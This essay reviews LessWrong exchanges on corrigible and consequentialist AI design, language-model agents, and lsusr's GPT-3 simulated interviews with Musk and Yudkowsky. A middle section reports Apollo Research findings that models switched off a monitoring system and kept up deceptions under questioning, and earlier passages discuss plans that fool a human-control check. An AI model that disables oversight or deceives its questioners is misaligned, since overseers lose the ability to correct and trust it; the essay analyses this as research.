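Byrnes's solution is to give an AI goals about the future along with preferences of other kinds. His example is a paperclip maximizer that considers many plans, scores each on two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and "the humans will remain in control", and then combines the scores. If seizing every factory gets 10 for paperclips and 0 for control, while asking permission to build one more factory gets 6 and 9, then asking permission has the higher simple average,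 7.5 to 5.

lsusr objects that both ideas are about the future, so this is still a consequentialist machine. The part that checks for human control will have bugs, and then "the machine will turn the universe into paperclips". In the example, it would be enough for the machine to mistake some clever way of seizing the factories for one that leaves people in control and score it 9 instead of 0. That plan would then average 9.5 and win. lsusr thinks that a properly non-consequentialist design shouldn't need a rule about human control, because it should have no way of interfering with its masters' intentions.

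In a reply reproduced in *All of lsusr's Comments + Replies*, Byrnes takes a position between two views. He says Yudkowsky expects powerful AIs to decide everything by their preferences about the future, while lsusr, maybe the researcher Richard Ngo, and people enthusiastic about GPT-3 or about AI as a mere tool expect them to have no such preferences. Byrnes wants AIs that have some preferences about the future as well as other kinds of preferences.

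Byrnes rejects lsusr's side because he doesn't think its machines are powerful enough. He says systems like GPT-3 can do many neat things, but sooner or later somebody will build a dangerous, accident-prone consequentialist AI. He argues that people therefore need a safe AI that can help with that problem, either by having good original ideas in alignment research or by inventing powerful new technologies. He thinks an AI can do this only if it reasons from ends to means and sets itself new intermediate goals.

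Byrnes also answers the charge that his proposal is consequentialist after all. "Humans will eventually wind up in control" is purely about the future, but "humans will remain in control" is not. A plan that takes power away from people for fifty years and then hands it back satisfies only the first. Byrnes is right about this distinction, but it doesn't help much with lsusr's worry about bugs, which Byrnes agrees is very important. His post suggests that the AI could notice when a plan leads to unfamiliar situations where its concepts break down, and either rate the plan lower or ask a person. He says this doesn't settle the matter.

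Another commenter also argues that if a recognizer judges whether a plan is corrigible, fooling the recognizer becomes part of making a plan that works. Byrnes replies with the example of Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. She would refuse a machine that made her falsely believe she had saved it, because she wants the forest saved, not a signal in her head. But he admits that Sally and her colleague Ahmed might disagree about whether moving every tree and animal to another planet counts as saving the rainforest. A powerful optimizer would probably find many cases like that, and it might act on its own interpretation before anyone had discussed the difference.

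### Stateless models inside agents

Language models have since provided a fairly direct test. A language model on its own is close to lsusr's stateless system. It takes in text and produces a continuation, and its weights stay the same. An agent is a model plus a program around it, called a scaffold, that runs the model repeatedly. The scaffold carries out the model's commands, adds the results to the text, and may save notes in files. The model keeps no memory between runs, but the text and files carry information from one run to the next, like the chessboard. MIT FutureTech's *Just a Wrapper?* describes HAL, a set of tests that runs each model under more than one scaffold, typically one made for the particular test and one for general use. This makes it possible to see how much of a result comes from the model and how much from the scaffold.

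These agents can now complete long tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR put that length at about an hour for the best model of the time, on mostly software tasks, and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That length is now a day or more. Finishing such a task requires setting intermediate goals, such as finding out why a test fails before trying to fix it.

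lsusr was right that stateless systems would come first and that they could be very capable. But the step from a stateless model to something that pursues a goal for hours turned out to be much easier than lsusr's ranking suggests. Byrnes was right that demanding work would call for means-end reasoning, though he seems to have underestimated how much of it people could get out of a stateless model by running it in a loop. Still, an agent that spends a day repairing software isn't choosing its actions for their effect on the whole future of the world. lsusr's guess that world optimizers are hard to build could yet be correct.

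The claim about corrigibility has held up less well, at least once the model is part of an agent. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave models a goal and told them to pursue it at all costs. Some of them switched off a monitoring system after reading that it would get in the way. OpenAI's model o1 did this occasionally, and it usually kept up its deceptions when the researchers questioned it. The instruction was unusually forceful, and an operator can still stop the loop. But the models did interfere with oversight, and lsusr had hoped that a non-consequentialist design would have no means of doing so.

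lsusr's doubts about scale have had mixed luck. In the comment on the four-step argument, lsusr was "bearish on applying the scaling hypothesis to existing architectures", the hypothesis being that bigger models with more data and computing power will keep getting smarter. Through 2025 the leading language models kept the basic architecture of GPT-3, the transformer, and they improved enormously, so a bet against existing architectures would have lost. A bet against size alone would have done better, since developers also relied on new training methods, especially reinforcement learning.

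lsusr's quibble about the word "powerful" has aged best. lsusr wanted to separate how much a system can do from how much data it needs in order to learn. Language models train on trillions of words, far more than anyone hears in a lifetime, and become very capable anyway. Miriam worried about machines with good priors, but it seems that a machine with mediocre ones can get a long way if somebody gives it enough to read.

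## Dialogues with simulated persons and with a student

In "Simulated Elon Musk Lives in a Simulation", lsusr wrote the interviewer's lines and GPT-3 produced Musk's, unlike Xenophon's lines, which lsusr wrote. The dialogue dates from 2021 and was finished by the start of October, when Clearer Thinking broadcast it. GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so when it is given an interview whose next line begins with Musk's name, it produces something that Musk might plausibly say.

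### The simulated Musk

lsusr asks Musk to repeat his well-known argument that we probably live in a simulation. Forty years ago, he says, we had Pong, a video game with two rectangles and a dot. Games are now photorealistic, and if they keep improving at any rate at all, they will become indistinguishable from reality. The odds that we are in "base reality", the world that nobody is simulating, must then be one in billions. Musk leaves out two steps. Somebody has to run billions of such games, and the characters in them must have experiences, since otherwise anyone who has experiences can't be one of those characters.

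lsusr replies that Musk has his own odds wrong, because lsusr is simulating him right now. (In the recording lsusr tells him that he underestimates his chance of being in base reality. It should be "overestimates", since lsusr goes on to put the chance at zero.) lsusr tells him to look out of the window, promises a green sky, and delivers a pink one. Musk says he needs to lie down.

Musk learns about his situation only because lsusr tells him. The window exists only as a sentence that lsusr added to the text. Stories in which a man's sky changes colour tend to describe his astonishment next, so GPT-3 does too. lsusr gives roughly this explanation when Musk asks whether the simulation uses the Standard Model of particle physics. Musk's universe is implied by a text autocompleter, not run by a physics simulator, much as a novel implies a world around its plot, and he exists "the same way Mordor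 from the Lord of the Rings exists".

Musk feels sick and asks how lsusr can be so cavalier. lsusr answers that nobody in Musk's universe has qualia, or subjective experiences such as the feeling of pain. lsusr says they are philosophical zombies, which behave like people but feel nothing, and so they have no moral significance. Musk protests that he is a person with a mind and feelings. lsusr says that nothing he can do would prove it. When Musk asks whether he is just a thing, like a dog or an insect, lsusr says he is less than that, because dogs and insects are real. The dialogue ends with a notice that Musk has left the chat.

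If nothing Musk says could be evidence that he is a person, his failure to persuade lsusr isn't evidence that he's not one. lsusr's certainty therefore has to rest on what GPT-3 is. OpenAI trained it on human writing, which is full of people insisting that they feel things, so it would produce such lines whether or not it felt anything. That makes Musk's protests very weak evidence of feeling, but it doesn't justify lsusr's claim to know "for a fact" that he isn't a person.

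lsusr also selected the protests. According to Clearer Thinking, lsusr generated roughly five extra outputs for each of Musk's replies, while the podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, mostly stopped at two attempts in his own interview with GPT-3. A reader of lsusr's other simulated interview, the one with Yudkowsky, proposed measuring this kind of help in bits. One bit is the power to choose between two equally likely halves of what the model might produce. A free choice among six candidates is worth log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Musk has about 25 replies, so lsusr could have contributed up to 65 bits, which amounts to picking one conversation out of 6²⁵, or nearly 3 × 10¹⁹. The true figure is surely lower, but if Musk shrugged in some of the drafts, readers never saw it.

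In the comments on the Yudkowsky interview, one reader felt misled because human intervention had hidden GPT-3's inability to stay coherent for long. Lsusr then described rarely trying more than ten outputs for a reply, often changing the prompt, cutting long answers short, and sometimes keeping the first half of an answer and regenerating the rest. When the economist Robin Hanson interrupted in one output, lsusr edited him out.

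### If lsusr had made it all up

One reader who later found the Musk dialogue thought it was bad to abuse things that can show distress like this, to some extent regardless of whether they are conscious. The reader wrote that people get only one chance to show how they treat digital minds while those minds are helpless. The reader then raised a difficulty for this view by asking what would be different if lsusr had imagined the whole dialogue.

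If it is wrong to produce a display of distress regardless of who or what is behind it, then nothing would be different, and most novelists would be doing something wrong. The imagined version might even contain more suffering, because a writer who vividly imagines a frightened man can feel some of the fear. In another comment in the thread, someone asks what a writer does when the characters complain.

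The remark about having one chance suggests a better reason for restraint. A novelist knows where a character's pleas come from, having written them. lsusr received pleas that no person had written, and practised overriding them. Someone who gets used to overriding GPT-3's pleas may do the same with a later system whose pleas deserve more credit. That would be a real difference between the two versions, though it depends on how far such habits carry over, which nobody has shown here.

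A second reader answered that lsusr could not have invented the dialogue, because it casts the lsusr character as "a heartless unthinking villain" and writers are usually too fond of themselves to do that on purpose. This reader wondered whether lsusr had noticed the problem and published anyway, since the suffering had arguably already happened and might as well be recorded. The argument about authorship is weak, because lsusr, not GPT-3, wrote the heartless lines and picked the pleas that make them sound heartless.

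The second reader also compared lsusr to a journalist who interviews people in terrible trouble, then leaves to look for the next story. That is a serious charge if there was somebody in trouble. But in that case, the GPT-3 drafts that lsusr discarded, roughly five for every reply kept, matter too. Both readers object only to what lsusr published.

The Yudkowsky interview has a similar ending. lsusr invites the simulated Yudkowsky to break out of his simulation, and he answers that the only way out is for lsusr to kill him. lsusr agrees that ending the interview technically kills him. The simulated Yudkowsky repeats "You are killing me" until the interview stops, and once more after it. One reader found this "terribly vivid". In his first line, however, he had volunteered that he wasn't real and asked lsusr not to take his word too seriously. GPT-3 produced one character who insists that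 he is a person and another who insists that he isn't, depending on the prompt and on what lsusr kept, so neither character's claim is much evidence of whether he is a person.

### The real lsusr

lsusr's reply in the Musk thread turned the question on its author. lsusr's public writings are part of the training data of language models, so the simulated lsusrs outnumber the original. "Many of us believe we are the real one," lsusr wrote. "Not all of us are correct." This fits awkwardly with the interviewer's line about zombies, although a zombie could perhaps have beliefs of a kind, if a belief is just a state that guides what one says and does.

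Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime LessWrong writer, had made a similar joke under the Yudkowsky interview. He warned that people who leave a lot of writing online let strangers simulate them. He added that he might never have commented on the post, and that somebody might be asking an AI what he would have said. A reader then tried it and reported that the simulated Wei Dai had deleted his comment.

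Even if a model can imitate lsusr's posts, whether the imitations outnumber the original depends on what counts as one lsusr. If 10,000 people each ask a model for a paragraph in lsusr's style, and each paragraph takes ten seconds to generate, there will have been 10,000 simulated lsusrs and one original. Together, the simulated ones will have existed for about 28 hours, which is less than two days of the original's waking life. A randomly chosen lsusr is therefore almost certainly simulated, even though the original accounts for almost all the time that lsusrs have existed.

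lsusr must also be unable to tell which one is asking. If the imitations have no experiences, then anyone who has an experience while wondering about it is the original. ISPR's *Prominent people have more reason to believe we live in a simulation* (2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the simulation argument, on a related point. He thinks that people whom simulators would choose unusually often, such as Musk or Donald Trump, should raise their credence in being simulated, though not by a huge amount. A much-imitated blogger could reason the same way, but only if the simulations contain experiences like the blogger's own. A paragraph of imitation doesn't obviously contain any.

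Above all, the reply assumes that an imitation has beliefs. For a model to believe "I am the real lsusr" would normally take more than outputting the sentence. Someone who believes it's raining takes an umbrella and gives the same answer when asked twice. GPT-3 did badly by this standard. Greenberg told it that it had no stable beliefs, since it could deny knowing what emotions are at one moment and claim to know all about them at another.

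lsusr's experiments point the same way. At a reader's prompting, lsusr posted five unselected continuations of a single remark about cognitive biases. In one, the simulated Yudkowsky calls the grand unified theory of rationality correct but "utterly useless", and doubts that anybody's mind has ever changed on a matter of substance. In another he hopes to help people notice their own biases. The real Yudkowsky presumably has one view or the other, or some third view. GPT-3 had a range of things that he might say.

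Today's models can keep up a character for much longer, so instability is weaker evidence that they lack beliefs. Consistency alone wouldn't establish beliefs either. GPT-3 wrote both sides of the conversation for part of the podcast, and its imitation of Greenberg thanked his guest for coming on the show. It's simpler to suppose that GPT-3 was continuing a podcast than that it believed it was hosting one.

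lsusr's imitation competition of December 2025 tested people instead. lsusr wanted to know "whether human beings can pass for me" and asked for posts that readers couldn't distinguish from the real thing. One entrant, quoted with lsusr's *$500 Write like lsusr competition results*, had approached it as a tournament in rigging a prediction market and was surprised that others treated it as creative writing. All the entrants had beliefs, but nobody had to believe they were lsusr in order to write like lsusr. Even a perfect entry would have been no evidence of that belief.

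### The student and the debater

"A Socratic dialogue with my student", published on 5 December 2023, is between lsusr and Noam, the teenage debater. Lsusr's physics students can find out from homework problems whether they are right, but no such problem would show Noam whether forgiving a student's loan does more good than giving the same money to charity, or how many chickens' suffering would outweigh one person's.

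That gives a student more room to resist. lsusr also can't generate several versions of Noam and keep the one whose answers suit him best. But a teenager has reasons to agree with his teacher that are unrelated to the argument, so his agreement would count for less than that of someone who didn't care what lsusr thought of him.

The dialogue got a lukewarm reception on LessWrong, with 37 points compared with 108 for *The Teacup Test* and 56 for *Zeno walks into a bar*. A week later, lsusr published two more conversations with real partners. The first one with Ravid got 48 points, and "Embedded Agents are Quines", with the user DaemonicSigil, got 11. These scores reflect what readers enjoyed, which may have little to do with what the speakers learned.

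Later that month, in *The Dark Arts*, lsusr and Lyrongolem (2023) discussed how to win arguments without being right. Lyrongolem had won every debate that year in "public forum", a format in which two teams of two argue about policy. Lyrongolem calls the winning technique "ultra-BS". One version is to claim that a policy prevents a catastrophe so large that it outweighs everything the other side has said, even where the other side is right. In a debate on whether the United States should substantially increase its military presence in the Arctic, the catastrophe was a Russian first strike that would leave America unable to retaliate.

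This is hard to answer because even a tiny chance of saving everyone can outweigh a proven harm. Suppose the opponents prove that a policy will kill 1,000 people. If the judge accepts even a 1 in 10,000 chance that it saves all eight billion people on Earth, the expected gain is 800,000 lives, which is 800 times the number killed, and the opponents lose the debate without having made a mistake. The policy breaks even at a chance of one in eight million. Nobody can show in a few minutes of debate whether the real chance is higher or lower than that.

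A reader of *The Dark Arts* asked why the Arctic argument was clearly ridiculous and was told that such arguments are usually unsophisticated and describe very unlikely events. In *All of Lyrongolem's Comments + Replies*, Lyrongolem recommends the analysis only for settings where people have little information, such as debates before lay judges. A critic there objects to Lyrongolem's use of the politician Vivek Ramaswamy as an example. The critic says that Ramaswamy's arguments were on topic and in good faith, and that Lyrongolem is the one practising dark arts.

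The judge's verdict in such a debate is poor evidence about the Arctic. lsusr's victory over Musk has a similar weakness, because lsusr wins by declaring in advance that no reply could count as proof.

### Unexpected answers

*Socratic Persuasion*, a post on giving advice through questions, recommends the method partly because the adviser often lacks some key information, and an unexpected answer quickly reveals this. Xenophon can't supply such information, since he knows only what lsusr gave him.

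GPT-3 did a little better. The simulated Musk asked about particle physics, which led lsusr to explain what was and wasn't running. When the simulated Yudkowsky advised against making the main character the smartest person in a story, lsusr said that doing so was exactly what had gone wrong in a couple of lsusr's own stories. lsusr also asked how to write about rationality without turning into an inspirational speaker. The simulated Yudkowsky wasn't sure he could answer, but said that he wrote about what interested him. lsusr called that a good approach and adopted it. But lsusr could discard any reply that spoiled the conversation, so most of the surprises that remained were welcome ones.

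A live partner's reply is harder to discard. In the conversation about Socratic method, lsusr told Ravid that he fails to think of the other side of a balance when somebody praises one side. Ravid replied that he was pretty good at this, and had only been describing the usual idea of Socratic dialogue before adding what seemed less obvious. After they discussed how Ravid could know this, lsusr conceded that Ravid probably had no problem with reversing advice and that it was only an example, which withdrew much of the original diagnosis.
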